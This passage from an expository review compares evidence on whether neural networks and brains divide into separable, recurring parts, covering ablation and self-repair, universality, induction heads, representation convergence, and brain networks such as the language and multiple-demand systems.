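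The result varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In some, removing neurons reliably deleted the second skill. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping skills in separate neurons, although developers can add such a reward. Saha and colleagues' work shows that skills that share neurons might still be separable along other directions, which this experiment didn't test.

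### Components that compensate

Ablation can also mislead researchers when other components make up for the damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that removing one attention layer from a language model could cause another to compensate, making the removed layer look less important than it was. But they also found that removing a layer usually affected only a few later ones, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to study layers separately.

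In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes and found that the remaining parts compensated for the loss. The compensation was usually incomplete, sometimes excessive, and varied greatly between prompts. They identified two causes: a change in the scaling that the model applies to its final activations, and a small set of neurons that normally counteract the removed head.

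In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that these opposing influences explain most of the effect and are present before any damage. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion weights judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right answer. Instead of simply switching these neurons off, the researchers varied the strength λ of their true-or-false signal. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent, and at −1 it favours the wrong answer. The contribution *E* of a later component to the right answer roughly followed a straight line:

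E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is absent, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. Normally the component contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which counts against the right answer. When the researchers remove the signal, it contributes 1 and appears to compensate for the removal, although the same rule produces both values.

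Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded to it reliably, and 52 of those counteracted it. These proportions may not be typical, because the researchers had chosen components associated with words for truth and falsity. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the components' contributions fairly well at strengths in between. Outside the normal range of activations, the relationship was no longer linear.

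If compensation usually works this way, the connections between a network's parts may be simple enough to measure. Researchers could estimate γ and correct for it when they interpret an ablation. But Ahmad and colleagues mainly tested true-or-false questions, and components may interact in more complicated ways when a model writes an essay or plans a route.

### Knowledge that can be read but not removed

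In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) asked whether whole areas of knowledge have their own neurons. They studied three models with about 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. In one experiment, they compared four academic areas, including biomedicine and the humanities. In another, they compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

Researchers calculated what share of each neuron's activity went to each of four academic areas. An equal split would be 25% each. Of the 939,008 neurons in the three models, none had more than 60% of its activity in one academic area. When the models processed different languages and code, about 1% of neurons passed this threshold.

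The researchers then switched off the 2% of neurons most associated with each area and compared the damage with the effect of switching off the same number of random neurons. In the 7-billion-weight model, removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese text by 8.58 more than random removal did, while the loss on English rose by only 0.013. An increase of 8.58 means the typical probability of the correct token falls to about a five-thousandth of what it was.

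Removing the neurons for an academic area reduced accuracy in that area by 12 to 18 percentage points more than random removal did, on average. But accuracy in the other areas also fell, by 3 to 8 points. The damage was at most 2.4 times as great in the intended area as in the others, whereas for languages and code the ratio ranged from 37 to more than 500. Yet a simple probe could identify a question's academic area from the model's activations more than 85% of the time, so researchers can detect a subject in a model without being able to remove it selectively.

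Armstrong and colleagues think the training data explains the difference. Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, so training on one leaves many of the weights used for the other unchanged, while biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary and grammar. This is plausible, but they didn't train models on different data to test it.

The neurons for code were also used for other tasks. Removing them reduced accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did, even though the problems were in English. Removing the Spanish neurons had little or no such effect. Deleting a model's programming ability might unintentionally damage its ability to do mathematics.

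The study tested only groups of neurons, so "not detachable" means that switching off neurons could not detach a subject. Saha and colleagues' tanh networks would have failed a similar test, even though a linear map could separate their functions. Biology and history may also be separable along the right directions. They may equally be like the tasks that no map could separate, because both subjects rely on the same reading and reasoning.

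### The scale of the evidence

The experiments separate very different things, in networks of very different sizes:

| What came apart | Largest network | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of unrelated tasks | 256 neurons | Ablating each function mostly spared the other |
| Parts of all the main weight tables | 67 million weights | The parts withstood some damaging ablations but not others |
| Grammar and meaning | 1.5 billion weights | Each subspace matched the right kind of sentence |
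| Languages and code | 7 billion weights | Ablating neurons did little harm to the other languages or code |

The best large-scale causal evidence is for languages and code, which are easy to distinguish using only the text. The attempt to divide a whole language model into small parts used a model about a hundred times smaller. GPT-3, from 2020, is about 2,600 times the size of that smaller model.

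Dangerous tendencies may be more like academic subjects than languages. Honest and deceptive answers use mostly the same words, so if Armstrong and colleagues are right about the cause, training a model would be unlikely to confine deception to separate neurons. A linear map might still separate honest from deceptive answers, but researchers would need reliable examples of the model being deceptive to find that map.

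## Whether the same mechanisms recur across models and tasks

Bushnaq and colleagues needed 150 parts to explain how one small model predicts a single pronoun. Such work is more worthwhile if much of it carries over to other models. If the same mechanisms recur, researchers can work them out once and then only check that each new model has them. Otherwise they have to start again for every model, and perhaps for every task.

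The same mechanisms could recur across models whether intelligence is one algorithm or many mechanisms. Ruthenis expects every general mind to run the same algorithm, but ten thousand unrelated heuristics could also recur in every model, because developers train their models on much the same text. A task may also have several short solutions, as the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition show.

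### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", which researchers call the universality hypothesis. Its main examples were two kinds of neurons that appeared in four image classifier architectures. One kind detects curves at particular angles, and the other detects boundaries between fine and coarse detail.

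Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. A neuron for fur and a neuron for dogs' bodies would be active on many of the same photographs, so a correlation between two neurons doesn't show that they detect the same thing. To test this properly, researchers would look for the same features in several layers of several models, then check whether the same pattern of weights connects them.

If the hypothesis is true in its strongest form, researchers could compile a periodic table of features and use it to identify the features they find in a new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and describes attempts to understand language models as practically doomed without universality. That seems too pessimistic, since an explanation of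 one widely used model would be valuable even if it applied to no other.

Two networks can be alike in several ways. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguish four:

- **Function:** the networks give the same outputs.
- **Algorithm:** they compute those outputs by the same steps.
- **Representation:** their activations contain the same information.
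- **Implementation:** individual components, such as neurons or attention heads, do the same job.

### Induction heads

The best example of a recurring mechanism in language models is the induction head, which continues text that has appeared before. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how it works together with an attention head in an earlier layer. Suppose a model has to continue "The cat sat on the mat. The cat":

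1. The earlier head copies information about each word to the position after it. The position of "sat" now contains the information that the previous word was "cat".
2. The induction head compares the current word, the second "cat", with the information at every earlier position. It matches at "sat", so most of the attention goes there.
3. The induction head copies "sat" to the current position, which raises the score of "sat" as the next word.

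These steps work for any two words, even a pair that never occurred together in training. The mechanism is therefore a small algorithm rather than a table of common phrases. One-layer models don't have it, because step 2 uses the result of step 1.

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads in larger models using repeated sequences of random tokens, which no model could have memorised. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raised that token's score. They studied 34 models during training. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. The models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text during this period. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing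 of this improvement changed too.

Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced their ability to learn from earlier text. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence that these heads account for most of that ability. Copying is also an easy case for universality because it takes two steps and is useful in almost any document.

Even for copying, the exact circuit researchers find depends on how they look for it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different inputs lead to different copying circuits in the Pythia models, but that they share a core. In the model with 1.4 billion weights, all 25 heads with the standard induction pattern belonged to the core. Two circuits can therefore look quite different because of their less important components.

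### Training the same network again

Gurnee and colleagues tested universality under favourable conditions, comparing five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they searched the other four for the neurons whose activity was most similar over 100 million tokens.

With so many neurons to choose from, some would match by chance, so the researchers subtracted the best correlation they could find among random mixtures of neurons. If a neuron's best matches had an average correlation of 0.8 and the random mixtures reached 0.2, its excess correlation would be 0.6. In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

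The neurons that did recur usually had a clear meaning. For example, some were active in medical text, and one lowered the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are often years. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that more than 80% of such neurons remained universal at later stages of training, and that removing them significantly increased the loss.

The low percentages rule out a single catalogue of neurons that would describe every model. They are weaker evidence against recurring features, because a search for matching neurons would miss any feature spread over many neurons.

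Small networks allow a stricter test, because researchers can work out the whole algorithm. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on tasks such as combining shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another has the same effect as some single shuffle. Given two shuffles, *a* and *b*, the network has to name that single shuffle. Addition on a dial is the same kind of task, with turns instead of shuffles.

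All the networks they analysed used one general method. They represent each shuffle *x* as a square table of numbers ρ(*x*), multiply the tables for *a* and *b*, and score each possible answer *c*:

score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

Here ρ(*c*)⁻¹ is the table that undoes *c*, and tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. If *c* is the right answer, this table undoes the combined shuffle, so the score is at its maximum.

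Several sets of tables work for five cards. The simplest represents a shuffle as +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Combining two odd shuffles gives (−1) × (−1) = +1, so the result must be even, which rules out 60 of the 120 answers. Another set uses four-by-four tables and identifies the exact answer. Among 50 networks that differed only in their starting weights, most learned two sets, typically these two. Others learned different sets, or more than two.

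Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the networks share a method but differ in the details. In modular addition, the sets of tables correspond to dials. There are 56 dials for addition modulo 113, so a network that uses five of them could have any of about 3.8 million combinations. Two networks will rarely use the same combination, but the same explanation covers both. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) similarly reports that no two of 32 networks trained on the same task had the same circuit, and that the average similarity between circuits was close to chance.

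Once researchers know the shared method, they only need to find out which version each network uses. For language models, they usually lack a theory of a shared method, and the details can vary just as much. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes six training runs of one small model. In each run, a different small set of attention heads did the same retrieval task. The important heads were in the first layer in one run and in layers 6 and 7 in another.

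### One circuit for two tasks

A mechanism can also recur within a model, which would save researchers from studying every task separately. In earlier work than their experiments on memorisation, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in the medium-sized GPT-2:

- **Names:** after a sentence about Matthew and Robert, the model has to complete "Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". It detects that "Robert" is repeated, suppresses attention to that name and copies the other one.
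- **Colours:** the model reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of the pencil. It detects that "pencil" is repeated, directs attention to the matching colour and copies it.

Of the 32 attention heads that mattered most for either the name task or the colour task, 25 mattered for both. The heads that suppress the wrong name were also active in the colour task, but their signal was too unfocused to help. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit work more like the name circuit, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The adjustment was idealised and not a practical way to improve the model, but the result is good evidence that the parts work together in the same way in both tasks.

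The researchers chose these tasks because both involve copying one item from a list. The known circuit for choosing a year later than a given one has essentially no overlap with the name circuit in GPT-2 Small. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews this research and warns against assuming that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

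Broader evidence suggests that different models represent the world in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that models trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, the shadows are the pictures and text that models are trained on, which all come from the same world.

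Researchers can't compare two models' activations number by number, since the models have different neurons. But they can compare which inputs each model treats as similar. Huh and colleagues find the *k* nearest neighbours of each input in both models and calculate the share that the two lists have in common:

alignment = average over inputs of (number of shared neighbours ÷ k)

If three of a beach photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, its score is 0.3. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers gave the vision model pictures from Wikipedia and the language model their captions.

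Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better had representations closer to those of vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence: few representations work for many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

They also derive what some models would converge on in an idealised world. Apart from a constant, the similarity between two events *a* and *b* would be log[P(*a*, *b*) ÷ (P(*a*)P(*b*))], which measures how much more often they occur together than by chance. If umbrellas and puddles each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, they coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the similarity is log 50, or about 3.9. The derivation assumes that pictures and text both preserve all the information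 about an event. Captions don't, but more detailed captions did produce better alignment.

The highest alignment Huh and colleagues found between language and vision models was 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that is high. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways that larger models can look more alike than they are. Many similarity measures rise when models have more neurons per layer, even if the activations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

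To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, so that a caption about a beach might go with a picture of a train, and recalculated the similarity many times. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Convergence largely disappeared on measures that compare all the inputs at once. Nearest neighbours still overlapped more than chance would predict, but the distances to those neighbours didn't match across models. With ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, chance alone gives a score of about 0.01 for one pair of layers. A score of 0.16 is therefore good evidence of some overlap, but it also means that most neighbours differ.

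*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between performance and similarity also appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. Other critics object to the philosophical interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models are aligned but argues that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations can't converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures can't establish what a representation is about. For example, two models might both place beaches near harbours, one because of the water and the other because of the boats, so an interpretation of one model might not apply to the other.

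### Different features from the same model

The tools researchers use to find features also produce inconsistent results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it and its match had a similarity of at least 0.7, both in what activates them and in what they contribute to the output.

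In Pythia-160M, 42% of the 32,000 features were shared between dictionaries. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, only 30% were. The proportion of features found in only one dictionary fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the others. Many of these were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another dictionary responded to characters inside longer words.

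An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results, as did smaller dictionaries and longer training. But both dictionaries in each comparison described the same model, so the differences came from the autoencoders. Researchers who fail to find matching features in two models therefore can't conclude that the models differ. The incomplete lists that Leask and colleagues found also don't come only from using dictionaries of different sizes.

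### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training may fail to reuse mechanisms even within one network, producing "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network uses separate mechanisms for what should be a single skill, for example one for counting apples and another for counting bricks. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the trees in the background.

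Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives the position of a point and outputs its colour. Researchers can plot any neuron's activity at every position to see its complete behaviour as an image. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network in the usual way to draw the same skull.

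The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them very differently. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and some neurons correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the conventionally trained network, the symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture with no clear meaning. The researchers also tried other directions, in case they were looking at the wrong units, and still found disorder.

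This is only weak evidence about language models. A network that draws one skull gains little from learning about symmetry in general, whereas a language model has to handle millions of related cases with the same weights. Claude's feature for 6 + 9, which is active in both cost tables and journal citations, is an example of the reuse that Kumar and colleagues hope for.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models includes a test in which GPT-3 added pencils, pens and erasers correctly all three times but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-3 may have had separate mechanisms for adding objects and animals, or one mechanism that irrelevant words could disturb. The researchers acknowledge that such errors are harder to find in newer models, but point out that better answers don't prove the fracture is gone.

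### Circuits after further training

Developers often continue training a model after its release, so researchers also need to know how long an explanation of its behaviour remains correct. The circuit behind a behaviour can move to another part of the model while the behaviour stays the same. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes how Pythia-1B learned early in training to match verbs to their subjects. The model first carried information about the subject mainly through an attention head in layer 15, and later through one in layer 13.

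*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports even faster change in a Llama model with a billion weights. The model's circuits for recalling facts lost many of their original connections during the first pass through new training data, even though that data was similar to the original data.

The kind of training also affects how much of a model's original circuit survives. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with training on example answers. At the point where each method performed best on a new task, reinforcement learning had preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites several studies in which later training mostly strengthened or reused existing mechanisms. In one, training a model on people's preferences bypassed an existing ability but left it in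 place. A model that no longer does something may therefore still contain the mechanism for it.

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied a more drastic change. They compared two ordinary language models with versions that developers had retrained to fill in missing words anywhere in a text. For each task, they took the 1,000 connections with the most influence on the answer before and after retraining. Their overlap scores imply roughly these numbers of shared connections:

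| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 320 | 160 |
| Choosing a later year | 450 | 100 |
| Combining numbers to reach a target | 16 | 60 |
| Filling a gap in a passage | 370 | 35 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining preserved more of the old computation when a model could work out the answer from the preceding text, as in the first two tasks. The overlap in connections only partly supports this, since the Qwen model kept more connections for filling gaps than for choosing names. The depth of the computation is clearer evidence. In the last two tasks, the average position of the influential connections moved from between layers 13 and 17 to around layer 4 or 5 in both models, while the name task showed no such shift towards the early layers.

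### Shared representations, different computations

A state-space language model keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token, as a transformer does. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) reports that the two architectures arrange most features in nearly identical ways. However, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) finds that only 5% of features transfer between architectures, and suggests that features that look alike often encode different information.

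These results don't necessarily conflict, because models can represent the same inputs as similar and still compute their answers differently, as the Clock and Pizza networks do. The recurrence of representations is better supported, since the evidence covers many architectures and extends from images to text, but it shows only a loose resemblance. The evidence for recurring computations is excellent for induction heads and a few small tasks, but the circuits for other tasks often vary between training runs.

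Safety work often depends on how a model uses its representations. Two models might both have a direction that represents dangerous requests, while that direction affects refusals in only one of them. Researchers who had explained refusal in one model could look for the same direction in the next, which would be much quicker than starting from scratch. They would still have to test whether altering it changed the new model's refusals.

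## What the brain and intelligence tests show

The human brain is the standard example of general intelligence. The debate over how its abilities are divided dates from the 1800s, when doctors noticed that some brain injuries harmed speech or writing much more than anything else. Researchers have since found some regions that specialise in one kind of task and others that help with almost any difficult task. Psychologists have also found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which looks like evidence for a single underlying ability.

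### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the classic account of a mental module in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists the nine features he had in mind:

- **Domain specificity:** the system handles one kind of input, such as speech.
- **Mandatory operation:** people can't choose to switch it off.
- **Limited central accessibility:** people aren't aware of its intermediate steps.
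- **Fast processing.**
- **Informational encapsulation:** it doesn't use what the person knows from elsewhere.
- **Shallow outputs:** its results are fairly simple.
- **Fixed neural architecture:** it has its own circuits in the brain.
- **Characteristic breakdown patterns:** damage to it causes a recognisable set of problems.
- **Characteristic development:** it matures in children at a typical pace and in a typical order.

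A visual illusion illustrates encapsulation. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the visual system apparently doesn't use that knowledge.

A module needs most of these features to a considerable degree, but not all. Fodor thought relatively low-level systems such as perception were modular, but reasoning and planning were not. Evolutionary psychologists later adopted looser criteria and argued that most of the mind consists of modules.

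Encapsulation is the most useful of the nine features for interpretability. If a system uses only certain information, a researcher can work out what it does without understanding everything around it. But if Fodor was right, this won't help with reasoning and planning, which can draw on anything a person knows.

### Faces

The best-known specialised region is the fusiform face area, which Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues identified in the 1990s. It lies on the underside of the brain and responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects. Damage in this part of the brain can cause prosopagnosia, or face blindness. People with this condition can't recognise even close relatives by their faces but may still know them by their voices.

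A few patients can recognise faces but struggle to recognise objects, which makes it unlikely that face blindness occurs only because faces are harder to tell apart than other things. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described a man known as C.K., who recognised faces normally after a head injury but had great difficulty with objects. When he looked at portraits composed of fruit and vegetables, he saw the faces but not the food.

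Some researchers think the region specialises in telling apart similar things that a person knows well, most commonly faces. In 2000 Isabel Gauthier and colleagues reported that the region responded more strongly to birds in bird experts and to cars in car experts. If this view is right, the region is specialised, but "face area" is the wrong name for it. Researchers who label a feature in a language model after the examples that activate it most can make the same mistake.

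A specialised brain region doesn't have to be innate. Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported in 2017 that monkeys raised without seeing any faces did not develop the usual face regions. Evolution may therefore supply a way of learning and a rough layout, while experience produces the specialised region.

### The language network

Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025) recounts how Evelina Fedorenko began working with Kanwisher, hoping to find a similar region for language. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) review the evidence for such a system in *The language network as a natural kind*. They ask whether language processing is indivisible or, in Herbert Simon's term, "nearly decomposable".

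The main tool in this research is a localiser, a short task that finds the relevant areas in each person separately. Someone in a brain scanner reads sentences such as "nobody could have predicted the earthquake" and then strings of pronounceable nonsense words. The areas that respond more to the sentences form the language network, which in most people is in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Its exact position varies so much between people that averaging many brains can blur it with neighbouring areas.

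The network responds to speech, writing and sign language, and it is active when people produce language as well as when they understand it. Its response to language is at least twice as strong as its response to any of the other tasks Fedorenko and colleagues compare. Arithmetic, logic puzzles, computer code and music produce little or no response.

Brain damage provides causal evidence that language is separable from other abilities. When an injury is mostly confined to the language areas, people lose much of their language but can still do mathematics, reason and work out what others are thinking. Many patients have several problems at once, but this doesn't count against separability, because injuries often extend to neighbouring systems. People also tend to recover quickly from small injuries to the language network. Fedorenko and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy, which also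 makes ablations hard to interpret in artificial networks.

Every part of the language network responds both to the meanings of words and to the way they combine, even when researchers look at small groups of neurons. The network therefore doesn't divide into the separate parts for meaning and grammar that linguists might expect. It also responds no more to a connected story than to a list of unrelated sentences, so other areas must follow the story. The boundaries in the brain therefore only partly match the everyday concept of language. Saha and colleagues think grammar and meaning might still separate at another level of description, as they did in language models.

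Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) argue in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* that the localiser method is circular, because it defines the language network by its response to language and then tests the same regions for selectivity. They also think that averaging over many kinds of language hides activity outside the network, and they doubt that the network would understand anything if someone could remove it from the brain and feed it text.

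The circularity charge is not very convincing, because a region chosen for responding more strongly to sentences than to nonsense could still have responded strongly to arithmetic. Fedorenko and colleagues also use separate data to find the network and to measure its responses. Newer evidence doesn't depend on a language task. According to Stanford University's *Brain scans reveal language-specific brain networks* (2026), Cory Shain and Fedorenko analysed 1,957 scanning sessions from 1,199 people and grouped together regions whose activity rose and fell at the same times. They found nearly the same network in each person even after discarding all the data from language tasks.

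In the critics' thought experiment, a removed part has to work alone. That is a much stricter test than removing a part and seeing what else still works. A heart on a table does nothing useful either, but physiologists can still study it separately.

### A network for difficult tasks

The neuroscientist John Duncan has studied the multiple-demand network, which seems to be the opposite of a specialised region. The network lies mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes and becomes more active when almost any task gets harder.

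Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, mapped this network in 449 people using three comparisons:

- **Memory:** people either watched for one particular picture or had to notice when a picture matched the one shown two steps earlier.
- **Reasoning:** they either matched objects on a named property or first had to work out which property distinguished one pair, then check whether it also distinguished another.
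- **Arithmetic:** they either listened to a story or did sums that they heard through headphones.

Of the 180 areas on each side of the cortex, 27 belonged to the network, and ten of these formed a strongly connected core. Individual areas responded somewhat more to one task or another, but they tended to become active together. Assem and colleagues suggest that the network selects and combines the information each step of a task requires.

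The multiple-demand network seems to be important for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on earlier learning. As the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Do we need language to think?* (2018) describes, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues found that damage to this network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, while damage to the language system did not. Only damage to the language system predicted performance on a language task. Because fluid intelligence is itself a general ability, this double dissociation shows that a brain can have a general-purpose system and still be separable into parts.

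The evidence for the whole network is less consistent. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* reports that among 227 patients, only frontal damage lowered scores on fluid-intelligence tests, although the network also includes large parietal areas.

Patients with frontal damage can also have normal IQ scores. *Binet's Error* gives Duncan's explanation that many IQ tests partly measure knowledge learned before the injury. Duncan himself tests for goal neglect. In one test, people watch pairs of letters and digits, report only the letters on one side, and switch sides when they see a cue. Patients with frontal damage can understand and remember the instruction to switch but fail to do so.

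Patients with goal neglect remember the goal and can repeat it, yet it doesn't control what they do. Researchers looking for where a model's goal enters its planning would similarly have to check that any goal they found represented was the one the network acted on.

### The same cortex for different jobs

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle noticed that similar layers and columns of neurons repeat throughout the cortex, even in areas that do very different jobs. This suggests that one learning procedure may serve vision, hearing and thought. The similarity is the main biological support for Jacob Cannell's view that the simple part of intelligence is its learning rule.

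*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes a study, published by Jitendra Sharma and colleagues in 2000, in which surgeons redirected ferrets' visual nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The auditory cortex developed neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use it to see, though less well than normal. Similarly, some blind people who navigate by making clicks and listening for echoes use parts of the visual cortex to process the sounds.

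These cases show that the input helps determine what an area of cortex does, but not how the area learns. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* also notes that many different learning algorithms produce features like those of the visual cortex when trained on suitable images. The essay presents this as support for a single algorithm, but it also makes the usual features in rewired cortex poor evidence about which algorithm produced them, or whether every area uses the same one.

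After nearly four decades of research, neuroscientists still don't agree that the cortex repeats one basic circuit, according to Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean, cited in Ghani's *On intelligence* (2017). The three suggest that the cortex may instead contain an array of different elementary units, like a microprocessor's set of basic operations.

The adult brain has separate language and multiple-demand networks, so if the cortex has one learning rule, a simple learner can produce specialised parts.

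### Neurons that respond to combinations

Individual neurons often have no single function. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. Many neurons responded to combinations, such as a certain picture in a certain kind of test, in ways that their separate responses to the picture and the test did not predict.

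Such neurons can be useful. Suppose an animal should press a lever when exactly one of two lights is on. One neuron, *x*, has the value 1 when the left light is on, and another, *y*, has the value 1 when the right light is on. No weighted sum of *x* and *y* with a single threshold gives the right answer, because if each light alone is enough to pass the threshold, both together will pass it too. A third neuron that is active only when both lights are on has the value *xy*, and then a simple sum works:

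x + y − 2xy

The result is 1 when exactly one of the two lights is on and 0 otherwise. Rigotti and colleagues found that the combined responses were weaker when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the monkeys relied on those responses.

In superposition, neurons represent several features because the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. Rigotti's result suggests that mixed neurons also make flexible behaviour easier, so a network might keep them even if it had enough neurons to separate the features. Functions can still be separable when neurons are mixed, because they can lie along different directions in the activity of the same neurons. But a neuron that computes *xy* depends on both lights, and choosing a different direction won't make it depend on only one.

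### Recording from a whole mouse brain

Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded from 279 brain areas in 139 mice, whereas most studies record from a few regions that researchers already expect to matter. Twelve laboratories used the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to centre it. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one produced a burst of noise and a short delay.

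The researchers isolated 75,708 individual neurons and tested which ones tracked each part of the task. To separate seeing from choosing, they compared trials that differed in only one respect, such as which side the patch appeared on.

| What the activity tracked | How widespread it was |
|---|---|
| Side of the patch | 0.5% of neurons |
| The mouse's coming choice | 4% of neurons |
| Speed of the wheel | Readable from 163 of 201 areas |
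| Reward or error | Readable from nearly every area |

Information about the patch appeared first in the classic visual areas, within about 40 milliseconds, and later in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. This is roughly what a specialised visual system would produce. By contrast, a researcher could read the signals for reward and movement almost anywhere in the brain.

The reward signal may largely reflect licking. During rewards, activity in many areas rose and fell about ten times a second, in time with the mouse's tongue, and Meshulam and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of this movement from that of the reward itself. They conclude that their recordings rule out models in which only a few systems produce a given behaviour. That conclusion seems too strong for recordings alone, because an area can receive a signal without contributing to the behaviour. They themselves cite earlier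 experiments in which switching off regions with relevant activity made little difference. Probes of language models have the same weakness, since they can detect information that the model doesn't use.

### Why test scores rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers found the same pattern in almost every set of mental tests. For example, people with large vocabularies are more likely than average to be good at rotating shapes in their heads. Spearman explained the pattern by proposing a general factor, *g*, that contributes to performance on every test.

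Statisticians can look for such a factor by finding the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between people. This combination, called the first component, accounts for somewhat less than half of the variation in typical sets of tests. It predicts success at school and work. But it only describes the scores, and several kinds of mind could produce the same scores.

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed this in 1916 with a model that contains no general ability. Suppose people have 1,000 uncorrelated abilities. Each test draws on a random half of them, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 500.

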